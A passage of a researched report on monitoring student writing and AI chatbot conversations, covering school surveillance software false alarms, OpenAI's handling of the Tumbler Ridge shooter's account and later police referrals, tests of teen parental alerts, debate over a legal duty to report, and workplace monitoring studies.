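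The educators in Singapore wanted accuracy more than speed, because false alarms would make teachers lose confidence in the system and missed cases would leave vulnerable students without help. They also wanted teachers to see the whole conversation. Yeo acknowledges that checking notifications adds to teachers' work, and that students who feel watched may stop being honest with the chatbot.

### What schools made of the alerts

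Schools monitored essays, emails and searches for years before they monitored chatbots. The best data on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained them through a public records request. The monitoring company Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

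One former student told Lurye that the software had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". Officials called members of a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures. The system had already deleted the pictures from the students' online storage, and only those who had kept copies elsewhere could show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors.

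A precision of a little over one-third is far higher than the arithmetic for rare dangers would suggest, perhaps partly because people had already screened the alerts. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, describe Gaggle's software sending a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school only if they think the matter might be serious. This supports the account of paid moderators at Gaggle over the survey of vendor websites, which found no such team. Gaggle also looks for many problems, such as bullying, that are more common than planned violence, and officials could take an alert seriously even if it was not an emergency.

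The Lawrence figures are public only because someone asked for them. Lurye notes that the companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, so outsiders can learn the rates only where a school has tracked its own alerts.

Bryan and Lurye obtained a larger set of records from Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state. Suicide was the reason for more than 1,000 of Gaggle's flags on documents, and threats of violence accounted for almost 800. In the year to October 2024, it issued alerts about almost 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four students, perhaps because they write more fiction. One of them had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. Other false alarms included an essay on the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends. Bryan and Lurye also found many serious alerts,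 but they don't report what share of all alerts were serious or false.

### What monitoring misses

Schools' alert records contain only what the software found. When student journalists in Lawrence tested Gaggle for missed cases, it failed to detect messages about self-harm, according to *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. Such tests show that the software misses some cases, but not how many. Gaggle also wrongly flagged artwork as child pornography.

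Alerts probably miss many students with suicidal thoughts. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 national survey in which 18.8% of American high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. In Vancouver, alerts flagged about 10% of students for all reasons combined, including false alarms. The comparison is rough, because Vancouver's figure includes younger children and the survey is national. Some of the missed students may have written nothing about suicide on a school account, so better software would not find them either.

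A Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it flags them.

### What happens after an alert

School staff describe alerts that led to help. The Vancouver counsellor receives three or four alerts a month, and in about half of cases the district contacts the parents at once. Often the family did not know anything was wrong. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, told Bryan and Lurye that this was the student's way of asking for help.

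Even a false alarm can be useful if the response is gentle. One counsellor said that alerts let her meet students she did not know and build a relationship with them. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but nobody can know how many of these would have ended in harm. For the same reason, GoGuardian's claim to have protected 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020 can only be an estimate.

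The response to a flagged message can also harm the student. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Lurye reports that police arrested her the same morning and that she spent the night in a cell. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that she was interrogated and strip-searched, and that they could not speak to her until the next day. A court confined her to her home for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

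Her sentence reads like a threat on its own, and flagging it for a human reader was reasonable. Earlier messages in the same chat explained it. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately, which discourages staff from pausing to consider the context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". A vendor can't control what a school does with an alert, but the same flag could have led to a conversation with a teacher.

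In Polk County, Florida, whose schools have more than 100,000 students, safety officers reported almost 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that allows compulsory mental health evaluations. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Without a record of how the students fared afterwards, we can't tell from the count whether the alerts helped them.

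An alert may also achieve little if the school handles the underlying problem badly. Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment and 281 for suicide. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Better detection would not have solved that problem, because those families had already told the school.

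### Outing, exposed records and public support

Monitoring can reveal things that students chose not to tell their school or family. At least six students in the Vancouver records were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert from Gaggle had revealed to an unsupportive family that their child was LGBTQ. In another Durham case, a teacher who didn't know the school was testing Gaggle promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and the software passed a student's disclosure to officials. Most Durham staff found the tool helpful, according to district surveys, but the board voted to stop using it in 2023.

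These cases show that outing happens, but not how often. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, mention reports in TIME that AI software flagged LGBTQ students' searches at disproportionate rates. They add that outsiders can hardly check for bias because companies reveal so little about when and why alerts occur.

What these tools flag also depends on their settings. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, points out in The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* that schools can customise them to look for whichever category of student or kind of content they choose. In 2024, 88% of teachers in CDT's annual survey said their school used technology to track students' online activity.

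In another survey, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Gizmodo, 6% of educators said immigration authorities had contacted them because of student activity that monitoring software picked up. Both percentages are shares of educators, so neither measures what share of students were monitored or reported to the authorities.

The Vancouver investigation accidentally exposed another risk. In response to a records request, the district gave reporters links to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that had no password protection and still showed the students' names. They included writing about depression, eating disorders and addiction, and excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots. Gaggle had saved a screenshot of whatever triggered each alert, so the monitoring itself had created this collection. The company now requires a login after 72 hours, saying it leaves the links open until then because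 emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and have to respond quickly.

Many parents accept monitoring despite such risks. Dacia Foster, whose daughter wrote the short story that set off an alert in Vancouver, called the release of the records "not good at all" but said she would also like to avoid a school shooting or suicide. Patterson argues a school could be held liable if a student made a threat on its computers. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed says the software helps understaffed schools notice early warning signs and be "proactive rather than punitive".

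Surveys also find broad support among adults. GoGuardian cites a 2022 Morning Consult survey in which nearly 90% of parents, teachers and administrators supported technology that "could help detect signs" of a student considering harming themselves or others. That description mentions a benefit but not false alarms, police or the reading of private messages, so the result can't show how many would accept those drawbacks. Students' attitudes are mixed, according to research summarised by O'Daffer and colleagues.

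*Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024) says that many parents don't know the monitoring software exists and that students probably have a limited understanding of how schools use it.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They argue that searching their digital files violated their First Amendment right to free expression and their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists, whose unpublished work the district could read through Gaggle. Administrators agreed in April 2024 to exempt the journalists from monitoring, but the students say the district never honoured the promise.

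In spring 2026, federal judge Kathryn Vratil allowed both constitutional claims against the district to continue (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. She dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because it no longer affects them (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026).

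By then the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. The district argued that the change should end the case, but Vratil rejected this because the district had changed its supplier and continued the practice. The district says it needs such software to keep students safe and comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act.

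The students also asked for records about the switch, including contracts and internal messages, and waited months for a proper answer. Vratil ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. In July she ordered it to pay the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000* (2026). The main case is still open. The court has scheduled a jury trial for January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

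### Whether monitoring prevents suicides

Schools often buy this software to prevent suicide, but researchers have little evidence that it does. *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021) reports that in 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found no independent research showing that such systems could accurately identify students in crisis. The American Academy of Pediatrics still considered the data insufficient in January 2025, though it called the technology promising.

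In December 2023, RAND published a study of how schools use AI-based suicide-risk monitoring and how the people involved perceive its effects. It later appeared in a journal as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). The researchers, who call the study preliminary, interviewed school staff, health care providers, parents and advocates. According to CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools*, some staff and providers described students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school would probably not have found otherwise. K-12 Dive reported that parents, advocates and some staff worried about data protection, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy.

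The interviews make it plausible that alerts have saved lives, because the staff who handled the cases could explain what they had known before the alert. But staff are more likely to remember a student they helped than one the software never flagged, and interviews can't show how many alerts were false. The researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. They recommended that schools track what happens to students after an alert and that vendors share data for evaluation.

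Benjamin Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle costs $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor, or about $5 per student per year. An extra counsellor could not read everything that some 22,000 students write, but could see students who already want help.

Two studies used larger datasets. In the first, Sumner and colleagues, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the monitoring company Bark, compared 227 students who had set off a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 who had not. They matched each student with an alert to five from the same school with similar levels of online activity, then looked for eight kinds of earlier warning sign, such as cyberbullying, violent content and signs of depression. Students with five or more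 kinds had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert of students with none, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 34 to 180).

The outcome in this study was an alert from Bark's software that the company's reviewers had confirmed by reading the text. The researchers had no hospital records or other evidence of what the students did, so a student who attempted suicide without typing anything about it could have been in the comparison group. The study suggests that several earlier warnings can help a school decide whom to check on first, but it can't show how many suicidal students the software finds. Its figure of more than 95% accuracy for severe alerts doesn't show this either, because high accuracy is easy to reach when real cases are rare.

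*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint, compared youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 American counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 other counties. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed over time so that constant differences between the groups cancel out. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021–22 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustments for population and region.

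This is the most direct evidence for monitoring, but it falls well short of proof, and the researchers say it supports only limited conclusions about cause. Counties that kept using Beacon may also have hired more counsellors or spent more on mental health after the pandemic, and any effect of those changes would be counted as Beacon's. County figures also include young people whose schools did not use Beacon. If the software caused the whole difference, its effect on the students it monitored would have to be even larger than 26.4%, which is a lot to expect from an alert system. GoGuardian (2025) acknowledges that the researchers drew no causal conclusion, yet tells customers that the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role in prevention. The data also end in 2022, before students widely used AI chatbots, so they can't show whether reviewing chatbot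 conversations saves lives.

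## What AI companies' reviewers have caught and missed

The best-documented failure of log review at an AI company concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier for what she wrote about violence. The public knows roughly what happened at each stage of the review, but not what the conversations contained.

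### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and human reviewers read the messages. About a dozen employees then discussed them, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

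On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13 at her former school before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) once it learned of the attack. Later that month, reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the earlier ban public.

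In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirms the flag, the human review and the ban. She also discloses that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name was public. The company then gave the account to the police.

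The first stages of the review worked. Software flagged one account among hundreds of millions, and people read it months before the attack, so a long queue was not the problem. Reviewers recognised that the user had broken the rules, and some recognised the danger. The process failed at escalation, when managers had to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

British Columbia alleges that the ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through the second account. Her messages there are not public, so we can't tell whether the software missed new warning signs or there were none to find. Even a ban that works stops the company from seeing any further warning signs in the user's chats, so if nobody has told the police, nobody may be monitoring the user.

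British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. That is possible. The police would have had eight months to interview her, speak to her family and check for guns. They might also have looked at her activity on other services. The Decoder notes an allegation that she had also acted out a massacre at a mall in Roblox, an online game. An investigator who saw both sets of activity would have had more to go on than either company alone. But officers might also have closed the file after one conversation, so nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings.

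### Why OpenAI did not call the police

OpenAI's reason was that its staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning", in O’Leary's words. A spokeswoman had earlier described the test as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The decision may have been correct under a literal reading of that test, since the attack was eight months away. If so, the test was at fault. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight, but it can miss people who are already dangerous and haven't yet chosen a date.

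Critics answer that OpenAI's own specialists saw the danger. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The complaint draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The complaint alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the leadership did not act on the warning. No court has ruled on these allegations. They are compatible with OpenAI's defence, because staff can recommend a call to the police that the company's rules do not require.

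An outsider would have to read the chats to judge who was right. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give them to the province. The province's privacy commissioner has also been unsuccessful. In February, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. It opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September it ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The investigation also covers ChatGPT's responses, including whether they could influence a user's behaviour.

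OpenAI has since adopted more flexible referral criteria, which do not require a user to spell out a full plan. O'Leary says that specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped to refine them, and that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, which it did not refer under the old criteria.

The letter dates this work to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. It does not mention anyone rechecking accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule. Rechecking those that staff had disagreed about would have taken little work compared with screening everyone's new messages, and it might have led OpenAI to identify Van Rootselaar while she was still alive.

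O’Leary also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the flagging software is. Altman later apologised for the failure to alert the police. Sharma said in September that the company had still taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors and families.

Journalists reported in July 2026 that AI companies had banned users for asking dangerous biological and chemical questions but had not referred them to the authorities. Some cases involving violence have also ended with only a ban.

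### More than 200 referrals in three months

In a post on 30 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and credited them with "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post does not give the countries or agencies involved, the split between threats to particular people and broader plots, the number of arrests or charges, or the total for any earlier quarter. The post also omits how many users and conversations the referrals came from.

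ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September, so OpenAI's two hundred referrals in the quarter amount to roughly one for every five million users. Such a low rate could equally mean that very few users are dangerous or that the software and the reviewers miss most of those who are.

Knowing the outcomes of referrals would give some idea of how often they are right, although arrests are an imperfect measure. A police visit may calm somebody down and prevent a killing without anyone being charged, and an arrest may turn out to be a mistake.

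Figures for earlier quarters would show whether the new criteria made any difference. If OpenAI made 20 referrals in the same months of 2025, its reviewers are now much more willing to call the police. If it made 180, the new wording has had little effect on the total.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that the company has not committed to any particular measure. For now, OpenAI supports the claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories, one about an arrest in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, apparently that of the financial analyst who threatened his former girlfriend.

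### The arrest in Brazil

A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT for about two months about what the police took to be a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. The BBC's Brazilian service reported the case in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* ("He told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son and was arrested") (Diniz, 2026). A later BBC account, available in Ukrainian as InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), covers the case into September.

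OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. A cybercrime unit in the Ministry of Justice passed the information to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June. The police moved quickly because they believed he meant to kill the boy by the 20th. At his house they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said officers confirmed everything the platform had reported when they arrived.

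The noose fits the farmer's suicidal messages but is not evidence of a plan to kill a child. In one message he claimed to have offered somebody 50,000 to kill him and his son, and investigators were still examining his phone to find out whether he had approached a hired killer. He spent 54 days in custody. A court now bars him from contacting his son or the boy's mother, and he has to wear an electronic bracelet. Prosecutors had not charged him by late September. Brazilian law generally treats a crime as committed only once the person begins to carry it out. The farmer denies that he meant his son any harm.

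His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says that his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that if this is a crime, everyone will have to go to prison. He also objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. Andrade confirms that the police received the farmer's user details and messages, but none of ChatGPT's replies.

The objection is serious because the meaning of "I would do it on Friday" depends on whether the user volunteered it or the chatbot had just asked him to continue a story. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the full exchange would show whether ChatGPT merely reacted to the farmer or steered him. OpenAI's reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation when they assess a flag, so the Brazilian police had to judge the case with less information than the company had. OpenAI did not explain to the BBC why it left out ChatGPT's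 replies.

A named child and a date a few days away are good reasons to act before asking for the rest of the log, so the missing replies don't make the referral wrong. But without those replies, the arrest is weaker evidence that log review disrupted a plot. The Florida case is stronger evidence, because detectives had text messages that the man had sent to the woman herself, and he pleaded guilty.

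| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user described | Scenarios of gun violence | Killing his former girlfriend | Killing his son, attacks on others, suicide |
| Identifiable victim | None made public | Yes | Yes |
| Date | None made public | By the end of the month | By 20 June, according to police |
| What OpenAI did | Banned the account | Told the FBI | Told the FBI |
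| What followed | Eight people killed eight months later | Guilty plea, eight years' probation | 54 days in custody, no charge by late September 2026 |

Both cases OpenAI cites had an identifiable victim and a deadline, so they might well have met the older, stricter criteria. The company rewrote its criteria to cover people like Van Rootselaar, who may be dangerous without having announced a plan. It has not yet published an example of referring such a person.

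### Test conversations that produced no alerts

Missed cases of violence are usually discovered only after an attack, when somebody searches the company's records for the attacker's name. Referral counts include only the cases that reviewers found, so they don't show how many were missed. Testers can find misses before anyone is hurt by planting conversations, because they know how many alerts those conversations should trigger.

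Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in October 2026 as *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Parents' accounts received no alerts for these new accounts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive topics, so the testers concluded that the system responds to a user's accumulated history and not to how serious a message is.

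A dozen or so accounts is a small sample. If there were 13 and each was an independent trial, the true alert rate for accounts like these could still be as high as about 20%. Even at that rate, parents would get no alert in four cases out of five.

The test does not show which stage failed. The software may not have flagged the messages, or reviewers may have seen them and decided they did not meet the standard for telling a parent. Reviewers might also have suspected that the account belonged to a tester, because it was brand new and went straight to the subject of suicide. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

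OpenAI's policy reserves alerts to parents for "rare cases" of possible acute distress, and the company has never promised one for every worrying message. Waiting for a pattern across conversations reduces false alarms, and parents who are notified about every sad poem will soon stop reading the notices. But a teenager may mention suicide to a chatbot only once, and it is hard to see why an explicit statement should need weeks of history to trigger an alert. OpenAI had also just announced extra notifications for several subjects, including disordered eating.

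The alerts matter more because ChatGPT itself is unreliable in these conversations. After OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August, ChatGPT failed to point the user towards crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the Youth AI Safety Institute thought it should have. The teenage safeguards also don't protect some teenagers. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

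The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. The institute takes money from technology companies, including the makers of some products it rates, though it says they have no influence over its findings. Before the test came out, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argued against exclusion, comparing keeping teenagers away from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. A parent could accept that argument for access and still expect the alerts to work.

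### Organised misuse

AI companies also look for groups that use their chatbots for fraud or political manipulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about some of the operations they find. This differs from judging whether one angry person is dangerous, because an organised operation tends to use several accounts and to post its output on the open internet, where investigators can compare it with the logs.

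OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Investigators started with social media posts that the operators had written with AI, and from there found a website full of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operators had also tried to hide where they came from. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

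Reports like this are good evidence that investigators can uncover a whole operation starting from a few suspicious chats. Outsiders can check part of the report because the website and posts were public, which they can't do with a police referral. They still have to trust the company about who ran the accounts and what those users typed.

The reports contain much less information about how many operations go unnoticed. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they can describe only the ones they found. An operation that writes its posts with a model running on its own computers leaves no log with OpenAI or Anthropic. A ban also doesn't show that an operation has stopped, because its staff may open new accounts or move to another chatbot.

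### Should companies have a legal duty to report?

British Columbia is asking the court to make OpenAI change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, and to award damages for the province's costs, including rebuilding the school. More than 30 survivors and victims' families have brought their own cases in California. Sharma has also called for national rules, saying that the shooting "highlights the urgent need for strong national safeguards", according to Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*.

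The victims' case is based on what OpenAI knew. The company had read the user's messages and thought them bad enough to ban the user. People in Tumbler Ridge didn't have that information, so they couldn't act on it. If referral is voluntary, the company alone decides how much risk other people should bear, and it has commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for reporting its customers.

This claim is separate from the charge that a chatbot's answers helped somebody to kill, because a company could fail to pass on a warning even if it was blameless for everything its chatbot wrote. In April, Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that it did and says the chatbot supplied only information that was already public.

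*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is a precedent of sorts. California's supreme court held that psychotherapists who conclude that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But therapists have met their patients and have only a few dozen of them, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers among a billion users.

That difference in scale is the main practical objection to a broad duty to report. To take invented figures, suppose that in one quarter one in 100,000 of those billion users wrote something as worrying as Van Rootselaar did, and that ten of them would go on to attack somebody. A duty to report them all would give the police 10,000 names, and 9,990 of those people would never have hurt anyone. Whether that is tolerable depends largely on what the police do next. A chance to stop ten attacks justifies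 a short conversation at each person's door, but not 54 days in custody.

Civil-liberties objections concern those 9,990 people. Fernandes thinks the Brazilian referral was defensible because the supposed victim was a particular child the police could identify. She warns against making such investigations routine, because the police could then investigate anyone "simply because" an AI system had interpreted their words in a certain way. She wants safeguards that separate a real threat from an outburst, a fantasy or a deliberate provocation. As the previous sections showed, neither software nor human readers do this reliably.

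Patricia Peck, a Brazilian professor of digital law, would accept a narrower duty. She told the BBC that an ethical and sometimes legal obligation arises once a conversation points to a specific threat, with a definite victim, the means to carry it out and an immediate risk. She too warns against excessive surveillance and thinks companies should intervene only when the risk justifies it.

Peck's test would protect most people who vent, joke or write fiction. It also seems very similar to the standard that OpenAI applied in June 2025. As far as is publicly known, Van Rootselaar had not named a victim or set a date, so a law based on this test might not have required anyone to call the RCMP. A law broad enough to cover her would have to rely on reviewers' judgement that a person seems dangerous, which is much harder to define in a statute and easier to get wrong.

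A reporting law's penalties would affect companies' behaviour as much as its wording would. If a company can be sued over a killer it failed to report but loses nothing by reporting a harmless user, its lawyers will tell reviewers to refer whenever they are in doubt. Tennessee's schools already work under a similar rule, and a 13-year-old there spent a night in a cell over a joke. A legislature could reduce this effect by requiring companies to send the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and to record the outcome of each referral. Police would then have the context that Pessi says they lacked, and reviewers would learn how often they had been wrong.

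## Whether monitored employees break fewer rules

Penalties can change users' behaviour if users expect to be caught. Researchers have hardly tested this for AI chats, but they have studied other electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s. Monitoring has reduced theft in restaurants, but across many studies monitored employees report slightly more misconduct than unmonitored ones.

### The case for deterrence

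The economic argument is that an employee weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected cost, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that pasting a confidential file into a chatbot saves an employee $50 worth of work, and that dismissal would cost them $10,000. Pasting the file stops being worthwhile once they think the chance of dismissal is above 0.5%.

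Deterrence depends on the employee's own estimate of the chance of being caught. An employer can raise that estimate by reading more chats or by telling staff about the reviews it already does. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described a strategy of rare checks with severe penalties, which should be the cheapest way to deter people. Pierce, Snow and McAfee note in *Cleaning House* (2013) that employers seldom use this strategy.

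False accusations weaken deterrence less than one might expect. In the earlier example of a million conversations, most confirmed cases were false, but reviewers confirmed 72% of real cases and only about 0.05% of harmless conversations, so misuse still greatly increased a person's risk of being accused. However, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations a year would face a roughly 40% chance of at least one wrongful confirmation, if the errors are independent, and may conclude that following the rules offers little protection.

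### Theft in restaurants

Pierce and colleagues tested whether monitoring deterred theft at 392 restaurants in five American chains. Waiters could, for example, pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale. The restaurants installed Restaurant Guard, software that searched sales records for such tricks and sent managers a weekly report on the employees responsible. The vendor's installation team travelled from area to area on its own schedule, so the order of installation did not depend on which restaurants had the most theft. This let the researchers compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

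Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 by the third, perhaps because waiters needed time to learn what their managers could see. The whole drop could be due to existing staff stealing less. Employees with a record of theft also became more likely to leave, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report about them, so managers were probably not firing them.

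The fall in alerts probably reflects less theft rather than a switch to tricks the software doesn't recognise, because the restaurants' revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%. Sales of drinks, the main source of theft, rose by about 10.5%. Pierce and colleagues think revenue rose because waiters worked harder for tips to make up for their lost income. Some of the extra revenue may instead have come from waiters stopping other theft that the software had never detected.

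Some people respond to the risk of detection more than others. Pierce and colleagues cite a field experiment in call centres by Nagin and colleagues (2002), in which a higher risk of audits reduced made-up donation reports among some of the workers. Making monitoring more visible may also affect behaviour. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that let remote workers see more of their monitor's activity without changing their contracts or the monitoring technology. The workers did better on parts of the job that they weren't directly paid for. That result concerns performance rather than rule-breaking, and the workers may have been trying to please the monitor more than to avoid a penalty.

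### How monitoring can backfire

Most employees follow rules partly because they think they should. Monitoring can weaken that motive if they come to feel that their conduct is their supervisor's responsibility. It can also provoke resistance from employees who take it as a sign of distrust and want to get even.

For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment or work slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor workplaces that already have more trouble, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The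 monitored participants cheated more and were more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their own behaviour.

The article doesn't give the size of either difference. Deterrence was also unlikely to work in the experiment, because participants in a one-off study don't risk losing a job. Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted monitoring can prevent a specific offence with an immediate penalty, such as stealing in front of a shop's camera. If an employer announces log review but rarely acts on what it finds, its employees' situation may be more like the experiment than the shop.

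### The transparency paradox

Employees may also keep breaking a rule and put more effort into hiding it. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across the whole floor. He placed three students undercover among the assembly workers for a month. Their coworkers taught them faster methods, but told them to switch to the official one whenever a manager came near. One student estimated that a forbidden shortcut for attaching bar-code labels was at least four times faster. Workers could hide these shortcuts more easily because the open floor let them see managers coming from far away.

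In a second study, Bernstein hung curtains around two production lines, each with a day and a night crew, and compared these four crews with 28 others for five months. The curtained crews' output of defect-free devices rose by as much as 10–15%, with the average going from 216 an hour to 240, while the other crews stayed at about 218. In a stricter analysis that allows for lasting differences between lines, the gain is about 15 devices an hour, or 7%. Two curtained lines are a small sample, but the gain probably wasn't a response to researchers' attention, because the night crews also improved, and they believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing.

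The curtains blocked the view of managers and passers-by, while computers still counted every line's output and faults. The experiment therefore supports checking results instead of watching each step, but provides little evidence about removing monitoring altogether. Bernstein did not measure rule-breaking, though it probably increased, because workers behind the curtains swapped stations and tried methods that the official instructions did not allow. They no longer had to spend time hiding this.

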